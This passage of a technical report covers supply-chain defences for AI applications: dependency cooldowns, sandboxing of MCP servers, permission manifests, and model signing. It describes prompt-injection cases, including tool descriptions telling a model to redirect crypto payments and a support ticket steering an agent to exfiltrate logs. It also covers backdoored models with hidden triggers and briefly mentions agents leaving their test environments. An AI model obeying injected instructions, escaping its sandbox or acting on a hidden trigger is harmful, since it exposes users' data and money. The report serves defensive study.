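A simpler defence is to wait a few days before installing a new version. PyPI calls this a dependency cooldown and gives three days as an example. The Python installer uv already supports cooldowns, and PyPI expected pip, the standard installer, to add them in April 2026. GitHub says that Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates, has also waited at least three days by default since July.

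Three days would have been enough in all of this year's cases described here:

| Release | Time until detection or removal |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | Quarantined after 2 hours 32 minutes |
| telnyx, another PyPI package hit in the same campaign | Quarantined after 3 hours 42 minutes |
| TanStack | Public report after about half an hour, removal hours later |
| LiteLLM, October | Withdrawn the same day |

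This may be the most worthwhile defence in this section, because it takes almost no effort and works whether or not the malicious release has a valid signature. Many users could benefit, since PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version available. The March attack did not affect the official LiteLLM container image because its dependencies were pinned.

Cooldowns can work even if every user waits, because the people who discover malware often aren't ordinary users. Security companies download and scan new packages as they appear, and outside researchers raised the alarm about TanStack. A cooldown gives them time to find malware before users install it. Cooldowns will still miss malware that stays inactive for a week, or that runs only at one chosen company.

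Waiting also delays fixes for known vulnerabilities, which attackers may already be exploiting. Dependabot therefore proposes security updates immediately, and PyPI recommends combining a cooldown with a vulnerability scanner. A three-day wait would make little difference for a model with a hidden trigger, because people may not know what to look for and the model would look normal.

### Alerts and approvals for new releases

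Both TanStack workflow runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, a warning sign that nobody was watching for. The attacker's code had broken the tests, so the workflow skipped its normal publishing step, but the malware had already used the identity token to publish directly. The first batch reached npm eight seconds before the run reported its failure.

A project shouldn't normally publish from a failed run, so an alert for such releases would raise few false alarms. SLSA estimates that this monitoring would have detected the attack within minutes. Standard tools for checking provenance don't test whether the run succeeded, and TanStack had no alerts of its own for new releases.

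The alert would have worked only because the attacker was careless. In traeai's copy of the postmortem, Linsley counts the broken tests as luck and writes that a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. He suggests checking which workflow step a release came from. That check would be harder to evade, but an attacker who controls the build could still alter the files before the normal publishing step.

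An alert also comes after publication, when people may already be installing the package. npm usually doesn't let publishers withdraw a package that others depend on, so TanStack had to mark the versions as deprecated and wait for npm's staff to remove the files. PyPI can quarantine a package automatically when trusted reporters flag it. In the telnyx case, though, the quarantine came almost two hours after the first report.

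GitHub, which runs npm, says that since May 2026 projects can opt into staged publishing, which holds new packages until a maintainer approves them with a second login factor. With this setting, the attacker could only have used TanStack's stolen token to queue the 84 versions. The maintainers would have had good reason to reject them, because the tests had failed and no release was due. If the tests had passed, the maintainers would have been expecting new packages and might have approved the infected ones without inspecting them.

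GitHub has also closed the route that the TanStack attacker used. Since June, it has limited how less trusted workflows can change shared caches, and its standard tool for fetching code blocks strangers' code by default in the commonly exploited kinds of workflow. heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack removed the risky trigger and switched off its caches. These changes protect even users who never check a signature, but an attacker who finds another way to run code in a release workflow can still produce packages with valid provenance.

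## What sandboxed execution limits

A sandbox puts the same limits on a genuine release, an impostor's copy and a release from a hijacked pipeline. The TanStack malware had valid provenance, but if it had run in a sandbox without credentials, it would have had none to steal.

### Five ways to isolate a program

To read a file or open a network connection, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the operating system's kernel. The kernel checks the request against the rights of the user who started the program, so a plugin with the user's rights can do almost anything the user can. Isolation methods differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the plugin can still reach.

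Under process restrictions, a plugin runs as an ordinary program, but the kernel refuses some of its requests. On Linux, Landlock limits the files and network ports a program can use, and seccomp blocks chosen system calls. A container adds a separate view of the file system, the network and the list of running programs. Restricted processes and containers both use the host's kernel, so a kernel bug can let an attacker escape from either.

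gVisor, from Google, puts a second kernel between the plugin and the host. This kernel is itself an ordinary program with few rights. It handles most of the plugin's system calls and makes only a limited set of its own to the host, so an attacker who breaks it still has to escape from the restricted program. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, point out that gVisor slows down system calls and doesn't work with every build tool.

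A small virtual machine, or microVM (Firecracker is a well-known example), gives the plugin its own complete kernel and uses the processor's virtualization features to keep its memory separate. With WebAssembly, developers instead compile a tool into a portable instruction format, and a program called a runtime executes it. The tool can't make system calls and can use only the functions that the runtime supplies. The WASI standard defines such functions for files, environment variables and other resources.

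| Layer | Shared with the host | What a flaw exposes | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The kernel | With a kernel flaw, the whole machine | About 6 ms |
| Container | The kernel | With a kernel or container-software flaw, the host and its other containers | About 300 ms |
| gVisor | The kernel, through fewer system calls | First a restricted program, then the host if the attacker finds a second flaw | About 200 ms |
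| MicroVM | The hardware and the software that runs virtual machines | With a flaw in the plugin's own kernel, only that virtual machine; with one in the virtualization software, the host | About 100 ms |
| WebAssembly | The runtime's process | Whatever the runtime's process can reach | Not given |

Wang and Zheng gave these times as approximate, and benchmarked only their own process sandbox and Docker, the most common container software. They recommend a microVM where hostile customers share a machine. The travel agency runs a few servers for itself, so it could reasonably use containers.

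### Local MCP servers and the user's rights

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't supply any of these layers, so a local server normally runs with the same rights as the application that starts it. MCP's security policy states that the `stdio` connection between the two "is not a sandbox" and makes whoever deploys the server responsible for isolating it. A malicious server can run code without exploiting a bug, because the user has already started it.

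One-click installation made this easier to overlook. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server* warns that some applications could run the embedded command without showing it to the user. The project's draft *Security Best Practices* now requires applications with this feature to display the full command and get the user's approval, but it only recommends a sandbox. These priorities seem reversed, because the command that starts `weather-mcp` looks the same whether or not the package is harmless, which gives the user little basis for a decision.

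In April 2026, OX Security, a company that sells software security tools, argued that MCP's design itself is at fault. Its paper *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes a critical, systemic vulnerability in MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build MCP applications. An SDK function runs a given command with its arguments and waits for an MCP server to respond. If the command starts something other than an MCP server, the function returns an error, but only after the command has run.

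This is harmless when the developer writes the command into the application, but dangerous when the application accepts the command from somebody else, such as a stranger filling in a web form. OX Security found applications that did this, and its researchers ran commands on six live commercial services. On one, Letta, the web page offered only connections to remote servers, but the service behind it also accepted local commands. The researchers also report at least ten officially catalogued flaws in individual products.

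OX Security estimates the exposure at more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. The download count is a poor measure of how many people are at risk, because it includes repeat downloads and most applications that use the SDK may never accept a stranger's command.

Anthropic replied that this was expected behaviour. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that the company did not consider it a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with `stdio` connections and left developers responsible for securing their own code.

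Anthropic's answer works for a person who edits a configuration file on their own laptop, where starting programs is the purpose of the function, but not for a web service, where a stranger supplies the command and the operator has no chance to refuse it. Even on a laptop, the application has to get the user's approval before it starts a program. OX Security reports that Windsurf, a code editor with an AI agent, let malicious text on a website add an entry to the MCP configuration and start it without that approval. The immediate faults were in the applications, but a safer default in the SDK could have prevented many of them.

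OX Security proposed that developers list the permitted commands in advance, or set a flag acknowledging that the application will run arbitrary ones. The list would have to fix each program's arguments as well as its name. Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, allowed only certain programs, but the company's researchers bypassed the restriction in a single step because one of those programs could start others. OX Security also advises running MCP services in a sandbox, which limits the damage if a command gets through.

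### Permission manifests in AgentBound

A sandbox needs a list of what to allow, and few MCP servers come with one. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, borrowed a solution from Android phones, where each app declares the permissions it needs. Their system works in four steps:

1. The server's developer supplies a permission manifest that lists general permissions, such as reading files or making outgoing connections.
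2. When the server starts, the user makes these specific by naming a folder, an environment variable or a web address.
3. AgentBound creates a Docker container with only those folders and variables, and installs the server's package inside it.
4. It looks up the IP addresses of the permitted hosts, adds them to the container's firewall and blocks all other connections.

If the application requests a permission that the manifest doesn't include, AgentBound stops the server. The server's own code needs no changes.

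The order of the last two steps leaves a gap, because some packages, such as the infected TanStack ones, run code during installation, before the firewall rules are in place. The malware would still be inside the container, but it could send out anything already there. The firewall also has a weakness because it works by IP address, and many websites can share one address. Permission to contact a documentation site may therefore let a plugin contact an attacker's site hosted by the same company.

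#### How accurate the manifests are

Developers may not bother to write manifests, so Bühler and colleagues had language models draft them from each server's code and documentation. GPT-5 mini produced five drafts per server, and GPT-5 combined them. The researchers ran this process twice on 296 of the 300 most-starred servers listed on Pulse MCP, once with their own list of permissions and once with Android's. The two runs cost $99.25 in total.

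According to the generated manifests, 83.1% of the servers need outgoing network access, 79.6% read environment variables, 74.1% read files and 49.3% write them. At least 57% must therefore both read files and use the network (83.1 + 74.1 − 100), which is enough for a program to steal a document. The general permissions offer little protection against these servers, so protection depends almost entirely on which folder and address the user chooses in step 2.

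The paper's main accuracy figure, 80.9%, is based on developers' responses to manifests that the researchers posted to 96 projects. Seventeen developers accepted theirs, four rejected theirs, four were still discussing theirs and 71 never replied, so the figure is 17 out of 21. The developers who replied may not be typical. One who objected said his server called only web services and didn't need to read files. Another wanted access limited to the exact environment variables the server used, which AgentBound does when the server starts.

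Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers and compared them with the generated ones. The two versions matched exactly for 28 servers. They agreed on 787 of the 816 yes-or-no decisions (96.5%), with 17 possible permissions per server. The exact matches are more informative, because most servers need only about three permissions, so a program that left every manifest blank would probably agree on around 80% of the decisions.

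In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the generated manifest lacked a permission that the researchers had included. This kind of error is less dangerous because the server would fail at some task and somebody would notice. In the other six, the manifest included an unnecessary permission, which causes no visible problem and stays available to an attacker.

#### Which attacks got through

Bühler and colleagues wrote a server that tried to steal an SSH key, then ran the same code under different settings. Without a sandbox, it stole the key. With the network blocked but the file accessible, it read the key but couldn't send it anywhere. With the file blocked as well, it couldn't read the key. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents left their test environments also show that isolation depends on its configuration.

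The researchers then ran 14 servers from two public collections of attacks:

| Attack | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A map server and a weather server that switch to an attacker's address | Blocked | The new address was not permitted |
| Six servers that misuse files, commands or other system resources | Blocked | The attacks needed access that the user had not granted |
| One server that combines several attacks | Partly blocked | Some of its attacks only change the text that the model receives |
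| A time server whose description tells the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments | Passed | A different, permitted tool makes the payment |
| A WeChat server with a flaw that lets an attacker alter its database queries | Passed | The server needs the database |
| Two servers that put malicious instructions into the model's input | Passed | The instructions don't need any system resource |
| One server with a flaw in its own program logic | Passed | The flaw doesn't involve a protected resource |

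The researchers counted nine attacks as blocked, including the mixed case, and five as passed. That is a good result for attacks on files and networks, but the manifests were unusually favourable. For the first collection, the researchers used manifests generated from the original, harmless versions of the servers. For the second, they wrote the manifests themselves while testing.

An ordinary user would probably get the manifest from the attacker. A malicious publisher can list every permission the attack needs, and a language model that drafts a manifest from malicious code may include those permissions because the code uses them. The user would then have to recognise, for example, that a weather server has no reason to read the home folder. The experiment shows what a correct manifest can block, but it doesn't show how often users would have one.

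#### Added time

The container delays the start of each server. The five servers in the timing test took 89 to 321 milliseconds longer to start on a MacBook Pro, and 181 to 433 milliseconds longer on a Linux virtual machine. The map server's start-up time on Linux rose from 76 to 395 milliseconds. These times exclude downloading and installing the package.

Once a server is running, the difference almost disappears. Reading or writing a file, reading an environment variable and fetching a web page took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer in a container on the Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Linux. A language model usually takes far longer to produce an answer, so a user is unlikely to notice the delay, and speed is not a good reason to run a long-lived MCP server without a container.

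### Sandlock and MCP-SandboxScan

The delay matters more for coding agents, which may run dozens of short commands a minute. If each command needs a new container, 300 milliseconds of setup can take longer than the command itself. Wang and Zheng built Sandlock for this situation. It uses process restrictions instead of containers and doesn't need administrator rights.

Before a program starts, Sandlock gives the kernel the rules that a developer can write in advance, such as which folders the program can read. When a decision depends on what the program does, the kernel pauses the system call and passes it to a supervisor, a trusted program outside the sandbox.

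Suppose a plugin may contact only one named host. When it tries to open a connection, the supervisor copies the requested address, checks the copy and uses that copy to open the connection. If the supervisor instead checked the address and then let the plugin open the connection, another part of the plugin could change the address after the check.

The application can also tighten the rules while a task is running. An agent needs network access to install packages but often not to test them, so the application can withdraw that access when the tests begin. Sandlock can also collect a program's file changes separately so the user can inspect them before keeping or discarding them.

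In Wang and Zheng's tests, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a simple command, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock from start to finish. Redis, a common database, ran as fast under Sandlock as without it, but reached only about 76% of that speed under Docker. When the supervisor has to handle each message, a short exchange between two programs takes 55 microseconds instead of 20, which is still far less than a typical call to a language model takes.

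There is less evidence for Sandlock's security than for AgentBound's. Sandlock's developers ran ten checks, including trying to read a forbidden file, contact a forbidden host and exceed a memory limit, and all gave the expected result. The checks show that the rules work as designed, but they don't rule out a determined attacker getting around them. The threat model excludes flaws in the kernel. Sandlock also needs Linux 6.12 or later, so it doesn't help a developer whose agent runs directly on Windows or macOS.

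*MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, now called SandScope, that examines a server in isolation before anyone adopts it. SandScope plants unique marker values in environment variables, files and the inputs to each of the server's tools. It then runs the server and searches for the markers in the text that would reach the language model. If a marker from an environment variable appears there, a password stored in the same place could have appeared too.

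For tools that can run as WebAssembly, SandScope gives access to only selected environment variables and one folder, and it denies or mediates network access by default. This is stricter than an ordinary container, which typically includes a set of system programs. But somebody has to compile the tool to WebAssembly or write an adapter for it. SandScope ran half of the researchers' 30 test tools this way, but it ran the popular servers from GitHub mostly as ordinary programs. SandScope doesn't isolate those programs itself, so the researchers recommend adding Docker or Bubblewrap, a small Linux sandbox.

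Of 100 popular repositories, 35 completed a first scan. Many of the others failed to build or start. The researchers tested the 35 again with more tool calls, and 33 ran successfully. In 12 of those, planted markers reached the model's input a total of 60 times. One server returned the value of an environment variable, which is serious if the variable holds a password. Another repeated a made-up search term in an error message, which is harmless. Finding a marker is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of a vulnerability. A clean result is even weaker evidence, because a server that encrypts or summarises the data before returning it will not trigger a match.

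SandScope could help developers write permission manifests. In four servers, it detected signs of network activity that would not be expected from the tool descriptions. A developer who sees such a connection during a scan can ask what it is for before permitting it.

AgentBound fits servers that stay running, while Sandlock fits an agent that keeps starting new commands. SandScope tests servers before deployment, and a server that passes still needs a sandbox in daily use. Nobody has tested the three tools on the same attacks.

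### An e-mail plugin in a sandbox

The WeChat and cryptocurrency attacks passed because they stayed within permissions that somebody had granted for a good reason. The travel agency would have the same problem with its e-mail plugin, which sends itineraries through a commercial mail service. Suppose the developer puts the plugin in a container with no access to the agency's folders. It has one secret, the access key for the mail service, and can connect only to that service's address. If the plugin turns out to be malicious, the sandbox has these effects:

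| What the plugin does | Result |
|---|---|
| Reads the developer's SSH keys | Fails, because the files are not in the container |
| Connects to the attacker's server | Fails, because the address is not permitted |
| Adds the attacker as a hidden recipient of each itinerary | Succeeds |
| E-mails the mail service's access key to the attacker | Succeeds |
| Sends spam in the agency's name | Succeeds until the agency or the mail service intervenes |

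`postmark-mcp` stole messages by adding a hidden recipient. Each stolen message goes to the permitted network address with the correct key, so its network connection looks the same as an honest message's. The plugin can also use the mail service to send out any other data inside the container. The SSH keys stay safe only because the developer kept them out. If someone later gives the plugin access to a folder so it can attach PDF files, the files in that folder are exposed too.

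Narrower permissions reduce the damage. The agency could use a key that can send messages but not read old ones, and set a daily limit. Sandlock can restrict web requests by method, host and path, but this wouldn't expose the hidden recipient if the mail service takes its recipient list in the request body, as is common. The agency would need a gateway outside the plugin's sandbox that checks each message and rejects any recipient who isn't the customer on the booking. That rule is easy to write for itineraries but much harder for an assistant that answers general correspondence, where a new recipient is often legitimate.

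A sandbox around each plugin doesn't control what passes between plugins. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes a support ticket that contains instructions to collect a company's logs and upload them to an outside address. The agent reads the ticket through one server, gets the logs through another and sends them through a third. Each server does only what its permissions allow, but the agent moves the data between them.

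In the agency's case, a customer could send a message instructing the assistant to include other people's bookings in its reply. The bookings would get out through the assistant even if the booking server had no internet access and the mail plugin was not malicious. The developer Simon Willison calls the combination that makes this possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside.

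Wang and Zheng suggest dividing such a task into stages with different permissions. The stage that reads untrusted messages has no network access, and the stage that can send mail never receives those messages directly. Sandlock enforces the division, but the developer has to design it, and one stage can still pass misleading text to the next. The agency could let the first stage pass on only a booking number, which the second uses to look up the customer's address and itinerary. A malicious message could then produce a wrong number but couldn't supply the address for the e-mail. The drawback is that the assistant can no longer respond to anything in the message that the developer didn't plan for.

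### A backdoored model in a sandbox

Isolation works well against a model file that runs code when loaded. Restricted loaders try to block the harmful call, while a container limits what the code can reach if the call succeeds. In the Vertex AI test, for example, the researchers gained control of a single deployment. Neither method changes what the model has learned.

The application has to let the model's answers out of the sandbox, or the model would be useless. If a backdoored model recommends a dishonest insurer whenever a customer mentions travel insurance, the recommendation leaves the sandbox like any other answer, and the model doesn't need to open a file or make a network connection.

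A coding model can cause harm outside its sandbox through the code it writes. Suppose a company runs one in a microVM with no network access, and a hidden trigger makes the model leave out a password check in a program. The model stays inside the microVM, but a developer copies the program to the company's public website, where it runs without the check.

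## Who verifies signatures, when, and at what cost

A publisher signs a release once, but the signature protects only users whose software checks it. Researchers can count signatures because registries display them. The checks happen on users' machines and usually leave no public record, so the published rates cover only signing.

### Signing rates up to 2023

Hugging Face lets publishers sign each commit (a saved change to a repository) with a personal key. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) found signed commits in 132 (0.21%) of 63,182 model repositories copied in August 2022. Of the 199 organisations whose web domains Hugging Face had verified, only two had a repository with signed commits.

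Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, also checked whether the signatures were any good. These are their figures for 2023:

| Registry | Unit counted | Signed | Valid, among those signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | Files | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (container images) | Image tags | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Files | 0.2% | 48.4% |
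| Hugging Face | Commits | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Of the four registries, only Maven Central required signatures, as it has since 2005. Docker Hub's signing tool handles the keys itself and doesn't let a publisher upload a bad signature. The researchers conclude that a registry's rules determine how many publishers sign, while its tools determine how well they do it. Four registries are a small sample, but PyPI's history supports the conclusion about rules. Its signing rate fell after March 2018, when it removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing, and it dropped this kind of signature in May 2023. The SolarWinds attack had no significant effect on signing at any of the registries tested.

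Only 296 of about two million commits on Hugging Face had a valid signature. A repository can mix signed and unsigned commits, so a valid signature may cover one change but not the rest of the model. Hugging Face also did not publish its users' public keys and declined to share them with the researchers, so users had to trust the site's "verified" label.

### Defaults in 2026

Both studies predate OMS, the signature format for whole models. Its most prominent adopter is NVIDIA, which distributes models through its NGC Catalog. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all the models it publishes there since March 2025. According to an undated NVIDIA security guide, the company has only "started" signing models and aims to sign all of them eventually, but the guide may be older.

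The catalogue also includes other companies' models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature on that model shows that NVIDIA released the files, but a user still has to trust that NVIDIA received the right ones from Meta.

Many customers run these models in NIM, NVIDIA's ready-made containers. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, NIM automatically compares the checksums of downloaded files, but the user must verify the signature separately. To do this, the user finds the 64-character identifier of the model's profile, looks up the matching version in a file inside the container, downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and runs the signing tool.

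Few people will do this for every update, and the procedure has two gaps. The certificate comes from the same NVIDIA service as the model, so a cautious user would save it once and reuse it. Users who follow the instructions also verify a fresh copy of the model in its own folder, but the container downloads its files separately, so they still have to make the container load the verified copy or confirm that the two copies match.

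OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle signed models automatically during upload, so publishers didn't have to learn anything new. Kaggle used the uploader's account as the signing identity and showed a "signed" status on the site. But because Kaggle itself confirmed who the uploader was, an intruder in control of Kaggle could sign in anyone's name. The signature also didn't protect against changes made before the upload.

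Most common tools leave the stronger check to the user:

| Tool | Default | Stronger check available |
|---|---|---|
| pip | Installs packages without a digest from the user | Hash-checking mode |
| npm | Installs packages without requiring an attestation | A separate command, `npm audit signatures` |
| Transformers | Loads a model by name alone | A commit in `revision`, which pins the files but doesn't check a signer |
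| NVIDIA NIM | Compares checksums | Manual signature verification |
| ToolHive | Checks signatures on container images but only warns about failures | A setting that blocks the server |

NVIDIA recommends using pip's hash-checking mode to install the model-signing tool itself. This is good advice because an attacker who replaced the tool could make every later check succeed.

ToolHive, which runs MCP servers in containers, is the only tool in the table that checks signatures by default. Its maker, the security company Stacklok, writes in *From unknown to verified* that most MCP servers start through commands such as `npx` or `uvx`, which download code as they run. For servers in its own registry, ToolHive also supplies the policy for checking signatures. Its entry for GitHub's server lists the expected source repository, the workflow file that builds the image and the service that issued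 the certificate. Users can therefore rely on Stacklok's list instead of finding the right signer themselves, provided they trust it.

### Checking what a server loads

A check at upload covers the files that reached the hub, but a server may load a different copy months later. Companies that serve models from many machines often use Kubernetes, a system that starts and stops containers across a group of computers. Before Kubernetes starts a pod, or set of containers, admission controllers can inspect the pod's description and reject it. If the description identifies a container image by its digest, a controller can check the image's signature, and Kubernetes then runs that exact image.

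Models usually arrive another way, which *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes for KServe, a widely used platform for serving models on Kubernetes. The pod's description contains only the model's address, such as a folder in cloud storage. After Kubernetes approves the pod, a small program called the storage initializer downloads whatever is at that address and passes it to the model server. The admission controller never receives the files. It could look up their digest in advance, but somebody could replace the files before the download.

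Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that verifies signed models inside a cluster. Kliukovkin notes that it checks files already on the pod's disk, runs only in pods labelled for checking, and does not account for how KServe downloads models.

Kliukovkin, who contributes code to KServe, proposes putting the check in the storage initializer instead, because every downloaded byte passes through it. The company running the cluster would add a policy to the model's description, giving an expected digest, an accepted signer or both. In "enforce" mode, the pod would not start if the check failed for any reason, including a missing signature or a crashed verifier. The policy would also name the expected model and, where possible, its version, to guard against rollback. KServe's maintainers were still reviewing the proposal when the paper appeared in July 2026.

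To find out how much delay this would add, Kliukovkin timed downloads from local storage with and without computing a SHA-256 digest:

| | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Digest computed during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Digest computed afterwards | 203.6 s (+7.0%) | 3,406.8 s (+53.4%) |

The sizes correspond to models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hashing during the download adds almost no time, because the processor would otherwise be waiting for the disk and the network. Hashing afterwards requires reading the model again. The test machine had 32 GB of memory, which could hold much of the smaller model but not the larger one. Its disk could read about 131 MB a second, so reading 140 GB would take at least 18 minutes, close to the 20 minutes that the second pass added. A faster disk would shorten the delay.

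Kliukovkin's times cover only the digest, not the signature check. The signature check takes the same time for a model of any size, but it may require contacting Sigstore's servers.

A company can also package the model as a container image, which Kubernetes can mount directly. Admission controllers can then check the image by digest, although current tools need extra configuration to find the image in the pod's description. In Kliukovkin's tests, the first start with a 140 GB image took about twice as long as an ordinary download (about 76 minutes against 39). Later starts on the same machine took 11.7 seconds because the image was already there, while the ordinary route took about 41 minutes to download everything again. Images are therefore both easier to verify and faster for a company that often restarts its models on the same machine. The tests used one machine and files of random data,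 so the ratios are more informative than the exact times.

Even if the storage initializer checks the model, the files can change before the model server loads them. Another container in the same pod could alter them, and the initializer doesn't run again if only the model server restarts.

### Hashing on the graphics processor

A check at load time would close most of that gap, but it would make loading slower. Kliukovkin's 140 GB download ran at about 63 MB a second, which is slow enough for hashing to keep up. A fast local disk can deliver data many times faster, and then hashing becomes the bottleneck.

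*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) measured how long it takes to compute the digest of GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters that occupies 8.6 GB. On an ordinary processor, it took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. At the slowest rate, about 330 MB a second, a 140 GB model would take about seven minutes every time it loaded. Each step of the usual method needs the result of the one before, so additional processor cores don't help. The method also needs the data in main memory, while some newer systems load models from disk straight into the graphics processor (GPU).

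Sentry computes the digest on the GPU after the model has loaded. It cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, about a million for GPT2-XL, and hashes thousands of them at once. It then hashes the results in pairs until one digest remains, as in the tree that Sigstore's log uses. The fastest version reads the weights in place and needs only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL. A simpler version first copies them into one continuous area, which doubles the model's memory use.

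The fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU, with the highest figure for GPT2-XL using SHA3, a hash function that CPUs compute slowly. Model manifests commonly use SHA-256, for which the gain across all versions was only 1.1 to 30 times on the main test card. The gain was smaller because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. On a data-centre GPU, the SHA-256 gain reached 52 times.

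GPT2-XL was the largest of the five models tested, and the other four had 60 million to 143 million parameters. The results suggest that larger models gain more, but Gan and Ghodsi didn't test one with 70 billion parameters or one split across several GPUs. Sentry's digest also differs from an ordinary digest of the model's files, so it can't verify an existing OMS signature, and the publisher would have to sign the model with Sentry too.

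### An admission gate

Verification is easier to enforce if every download has to pass through one checkpoint. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose an admission gate between outside sources and a company's trusted systems. A travel agency that wanted a new translation model could run such a gate in this order:

1. Resolve the name. The developer identifies the exact publisher and version, and gets the expected signer from the publisher's own website.
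2. Pin the digest. The gate downloads the files once, records their digests and uses this copy in every later step, so nobody can swap the model between the scan and its deployment.
3. Verify the signature and the signer. The gate compares the files with the signed manifest, and the signer, model name and version with the agency's policy.
4. Scan. The gate refuses formats that can run code when loaded and scans the remaining files.
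5. Load in isolation. The gate opens the model in a sandbox without passwords or network access, and records any programs it starts or connections it attempts.
6. Decide. The gate allows, quarantines or blocks the model, and saves the reasons.

HiddenLayer, which sells a model scanner and helped develop OMS, says that a scan shows what a model contained when it was scanned, and a signature can show that the deployed model is still the same one.

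Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos make loading the model in a sandbox optional, because a robust sandbox takes a lot of engineering. In their example, a team downloads a model with no signing identity, in a format that can run code. The gate scans the files, quarantines the model, and reports what is missing and how to fix it, for example by converting the model to a safer format. If the company also loads the model in a sandbox and sees it start an unexpected program or contact an outside address, the gate blocks the model.

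The paper presents a position and an evaluation plan but no results. The researchers intend to test the gate on compromised packages, malicious models from Hugging Face and models with backdoors, and to measure the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. They also plan to measure false alarms and how often the policy needs exceptions. Those results will be more informative, because a gate that quarantined everything would get a perfect score on the first measure.

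Quarantine could easily become the normal outcome. At the signing rates of 2023, a gate that quarantined every unsigned model would stop nearly everything from Hugging Face. The agency needs rules that a small staff can follow:

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Expected signer, matching files, clean scan, nothing unusual during loading | Allow |
| No signature, but otherwise clean | Quarantine until a named person approves this digest |
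| Valid signature from an unfamiliar signer | Quarantine until the publisher confirms the change |
| A file the scanner can't read | Quarantine |
| Files that don't match the signed manifest | Block |
| An unexpected program or connection during loading | Block |

### Unsigned parts, new signers and emergencies

After approving an unsigned model, the agency can sign it with its own key. Its servers then only need to check for the agency's signature before accepting a file. This signature records the agency's approval of these exact files but adds no evidence about who made them.

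Signers also change for innocent reasons. ToolHive's policy for GitHub's MCP server names a workflow file, `docker-publish.yml`. If GitHub's developers renamed it, genuine releases would fail the check until Stacklok updated the policy. An attacker who had taken over the project might give the same explanation for a new signer, so a notice beside the download isn't enough. The agency should look for confirmation somewhere the attacker is less likely to control, such as a statement signed with the old key, and then change the policy for only that component.

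Key problems can cause many false alarms. More than 99% of the signature failures that Schorlemmer and colleagues found on Maven Central and PyPI in 2023 involved public keys, mostly ones that had expired, gone missing or been revoked. A developer who checked every signature on Maven Central would have seen more than a quarter fail, almost always because of poor key management. That figure is somewhat harsh because it includes signatures whose keys expired only after the release. But for 16.8% of the Maven files with expired keys, the publisher had signed after the expiry date.

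People who see so many failure warnings learn to click past them. A warning also does little good once the program has started, because a malicious MCP server can copy a password in seconds. Kliukovkin proposes a "warn" mode for KServe only as a time-limited stage, and stresses that it provides no integrity guarantee. Its proper use is to find which genuine components would fail, so that the company can fix those cases and switch to blocking on a date set in advance.

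Strict checks cause the most trouble when a company urgently needs a security fix and the new version is unsigned or Sigstore's servers are down. The company can make an exception that covers one digest, records who approved it and expires after a few days. This is safer than turning verification off, which somebody must then remember to turn back on. If nobody can confirm that the new version is genuine, the company can disable the affected feature or return to an earlier approved version that lacks the flaw.

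### What a small team can do

The travel agency may have one developer and no time to run an admission gate. Pinning and mirroring, which means keeping its own copies of the files, would still give it much of the protection:

1. Fix each model to a commit, each container image to a digest, and each package to an exact version and digest.
2. Copy the files to storage that the agency controls, and install only from there.
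3. Keep the list of digests somewhere else, such as the application's source repository, so that an intruder in the storage can't change both.
4. Compare the digests at every installation and, if the delay is tolerable, at every start.
5. Review updates on a schedule, and bring urgent security fixes forward.

Bandit, a free program that looks for security mistakes in Python code, has a rule called *B615* that flags any Hugging Face download that isn't fixed to a commit. It flags settings such as `revision="main"` and `revision="v1.0.0"` because a branch or tag can later point to a different commit.

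With these steps, the agency's assistant keeps working if a publisher deletes a model, and a stranger who takes over the publisher's old name can't change what the agency runs. The developer doesn't need keys, certificates, a signing service or cooperation from publishers. The approach mainly requires storage and time for updates. The first download is still the most vulnerable step, so the developer should verify the signature at that point if there is one, run a scanner and wait a few days after a new release.

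The agency cannot mirror remote MCP servers or hosted models because it has no files to copy. If the weather service also offers a version that runs locally, the agency can pin and mirror that version instead.
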